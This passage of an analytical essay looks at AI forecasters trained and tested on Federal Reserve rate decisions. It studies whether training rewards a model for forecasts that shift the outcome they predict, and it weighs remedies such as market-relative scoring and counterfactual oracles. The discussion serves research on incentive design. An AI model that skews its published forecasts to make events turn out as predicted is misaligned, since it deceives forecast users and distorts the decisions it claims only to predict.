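Some training methods give a model little reward for influencing the outcome, even when its forecasts are published. Suppose a model makes two attempts at a live question, 70 and 80 percent, and its developer publishes the average. If the committee behaves as in case A from the previous section, publishing 75 percent produces a 69 percent chance of a rise. The 70 percent attempt is closer to 69, so it scores better on average, and training pulls the forecast down towards the self-consistent 66 percent. Publishing 75 percent still earns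 a better expected score than publishing 66 percent, because it makes the outcome more certain. But that certainty helps both attempts, so comparing them against the same outcome doesn't show the advantage.

This protection is only approximate, and it depends on the method. If an algorithm instead compared each score with a typical score, the gain from a more predictable outcome would still count as success. The incentive can also return when a developer chooses between models. A company that publishes forecasts from two systems on different questions and keeps the one with the better live record may be keeping the one whose forecasts made events more predictable.

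### Routes from an AI forecast to a policymaker

An AI trading program could influence the Fed by moving market prices, but there is little evidence that such programs can trade profitably. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets on their test questions and calculated a profit of $52 on a cost of $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40 and 60 percent, and rate decisions are rarely that uncertain just before a meeting. The simulated bets also couldn't move prices. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, criticizes many studies for reporting accuracy without a realistic trading test, which would include costs and the effect of the trades on prices.

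A program's effect on prices also depends on the size of its bets relative to the market. According to Diercks and colleagues, the maximum exposure in a single Kalshi market is $7 million. A program betting that much could probably move a rarely traded contract on an unlikely outcome. It would find it far harder to move fed funds futures, whose price the committee is known to hear about.

AI forecasts can also reach officials as published odds. Mantic enters its system in public tournaments, and the results show that people take AI forecasts seriously, though not that any central banker reads them. If AI programs traded heavily on Kalshi, their bets would influence the prices that Diercks and colleagues want officials to monitor.

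Central-bank staff could present an AI forecast to the committee in a briefing, but the tools documented so far mostly help outsiders understand the Fed. In *What Did Kevin Warsh's Fed Debut Reveal?*, Foster (2026) interviews Mickey Fortune, a business-school graduate who used decades of Fed transcripts and speeches to build the FOMC Oracle, which simulates how current and former Fed leaders might answer a question. After the June 2026 meeting, its simulated panel leaned towards holding rates while preparing to tighten. Fortune also built a program that rates the tone of FOMC statements, but he warned that its latest score was based on only a few phrases. Nothing in the interview suggests that the Fed uses either tool.

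The least visible way AI forecasts could affect a policy decision is through ordinary users. Thousands of traders, journalists and analysts may ask the same model about the next meeting and act on the same error. Using several models offers limited protection. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little, although Grok 4 and Mantic's own trained model differed more. If the models all repeat the market price, they give the committee no new forecast to follow, but they may make a mistaken price last longer because fewer people will bet against it.

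### Treatments and what they cost

A developer can treat policy questions in several ways. The table shows how each affects copying and the reward for influence.

| Treatment | Copying the price | Reward for influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the questions | Removed | Removed | No training or testing on policy decisions |
| Keep forecasts unpublished until the decision | Remains | Removed | Nobody can use the forecast in time |
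| Score against the market price | Earns nothing in a test | Reduced | Needs hundreds of questions |
| Ask conditional questions | Reduced | Remains if published | Most conditions never come true |
| Train only on forecasts nobody saw | Remains | Removed | Few live decisions to learn from |

**Dropping questions about Fed decisions** hardly shrinks a large training set. Mantic's roughly 10,000 questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, a period with eleven scheduled FOMC decisions. Even five questions about each would make up only about half a percent of the set. The loss is greater for a developer who wants to forecast central banks, because the test would no longer show how well the model forecasts Fed decisions. Dropping them also leaves in many related questions, such as those about bond yields or the dollar, which depend heavily on the expected policy rate.

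**Keeping forecasts unpublished** is simple, provided nobody in the company trades on them. The developer can still prove when it made a forecast by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a code that hides the forecast but lets outsiders check it later. But someone deciding in November whether to fix a mortgage rate can't use a forecast for 9 December that is published on 10 December.

**Scoring against the market price** is the proposal of Paleka and colleagues. They argue that ambitious tests should measure how much a system improves on the human crowd, and that the system can then see past prices openly. With *m* as the market's probability, *p* as the AI's and *y* as the outcome, the improvement is

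(*m* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)².

An AI that copies the market price scores zero. If the market price implies an 85 percent chance of a rate rise in December and the AI forecasts 90 percent, the AI scores 0.0125 if the committee raises rates and -0.0875 if it doesn't.

Such a test needs a lot of data. Suppose the true chance of a rise is 85 percent at every meeting, the market-implied probability is always 80 percent, and the AI's forecast is always 85 percent. The AI would improve on the market by 0.0025 on average, but it would take about 800 meetings, or a century of FOMC decisions, for that average to reach twice its standard error. An AI can also appear to improve on the market by removing the risk premium in futures prices, which requires no insight into the economy.

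Subtracting the market's score from the AI's score has no effect on training under GRPO, because the developer subtracts the same amount from every attempt at a question. It can matter when the developer scores a published forecast on its own. A forecast that makes the outcome more predictable also improves the market's score, which removes much of the benefit of influencing the outcome. In case A, the best-scoring forecast under the plain Brier score was 83 percent. If the developer subtracts the score of a market at 66 percent, and the committee reacts only to the AI's forecast, the best-scoring forecast is the honest one, 66 percent. If the market is at 60 percent, the best-scoring forecast is about 73 percent.

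**Conditional questions** separate predicting the data from predicting the committee's decision. Before the October inflation figures appeared, a developer could have asked for the chance of a half-point rise in December if core consumer prices rose by 0.3 percent or more, which was Waller's condition for considering one. The forecast would have been scored only if the figures met that condition. A good forecaster would have had to judge how many other members agreed with Waller rather than rely on the market price for a half-point rise, which also reflected the chance of high inflation.

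But high inflation figures would also have changed what traders expected, so the question wouldn't have separated the committee's response to inflation from its response to the market. To separate them, the question would need a condition that also includes the market price, such as "if core prices rise by 0.3 percent and traders still see less than a 20 percent chance of a half-point rise", which few meetings would satisfy.

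**Training only on forecasts nobody saw** is known as the counterfactual-oracle idea. It comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A random draw decides whether people see each answer, and the system earns a reward only when they don't, so it can't gain by influencing readers.

A developer could apply this method to the Fed by hiding the forecasts for half of all meetings and training only on those meetings, which would leave four FOMC decisions a year. Users would lose half of the forecasts, and a leaked forecast would make that meeting unusable for training. The published forecasts would also be slightly wrong whenever publication changed the outcome. In case A, suppose the committee would rely on market odds of 50 percent if it saw no forecast from the oracle. The true chance of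 a rise is then 60 percent, and the oracle learns to forecast 60 percent, but if the committee reads that forecast, the chance becomes 64 percent.

Training on past questions already has the main advantage of a counterfactual oracle. Nobody involved in the decision saw the model's training forecasts, so the developer doesn't have to hide anything or give up any live forecasts.

How developers should handle the December 2026 question therefore depends on what they use it for. A company that builds a training set after 9 December can include the question with a forecast date of 10 November. It should record the 85 percent that futures implied at the time, and either show the model that figure or assume the model will find it in the news. If the question is in a test, the developer should report the AI's score beside the market's and shouldn't treat a correct forecast as evidence that the model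 understands inflation. A company that published its own forecast in November to readers who included many traders has more reason to leave the question out of live training, but it can still use the question to test whether its published probabilities are accurate.

### The case for ignoring the effect

A sceptic may accept that AI forecasters copy prices but still think the reward for influence is too small to matter. Most training uses past questions, which provide no such reward, and in live training it would be tiny. Suppose that in case A an AI forecast has a hundredth of the weight in what the committee sees. The best possible exaggeration would improve its expected Brier score by less than a millionth, while luck typically moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.15. No training run could detect that improvement from a few meetings a year. Traders also have little reason to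 follow an AI that doesn't beat the market.

The sceptic is probably right about the Fed in 2026. The argument is weaker when one person makes the decision and may see the odds directly. One of FutureWorld's test questions is which words Google will say during its next earnings call. An executive who has seen the odds can settle the question by saying the word.

The Fed's case would change if AI forecasts became much more influential. That could happen if a system consistently beat futures prices and traders copied it, if programs built on similar models made up a large share of trading, or if the staff quoted an AI forecast to the committee. Live training would also have to cover forecasts made and published weeks before a decision, to give them time to spread.

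A developer that already publishes forecasts can test whether they move futures prices, and it doesn't have to wait decades for enough committee meetings to do so. It can publish them at random times and check whether prices move more in the following half hour than at other times. If they don't, the forecasts are unlikely to be reaching the committee through the market.
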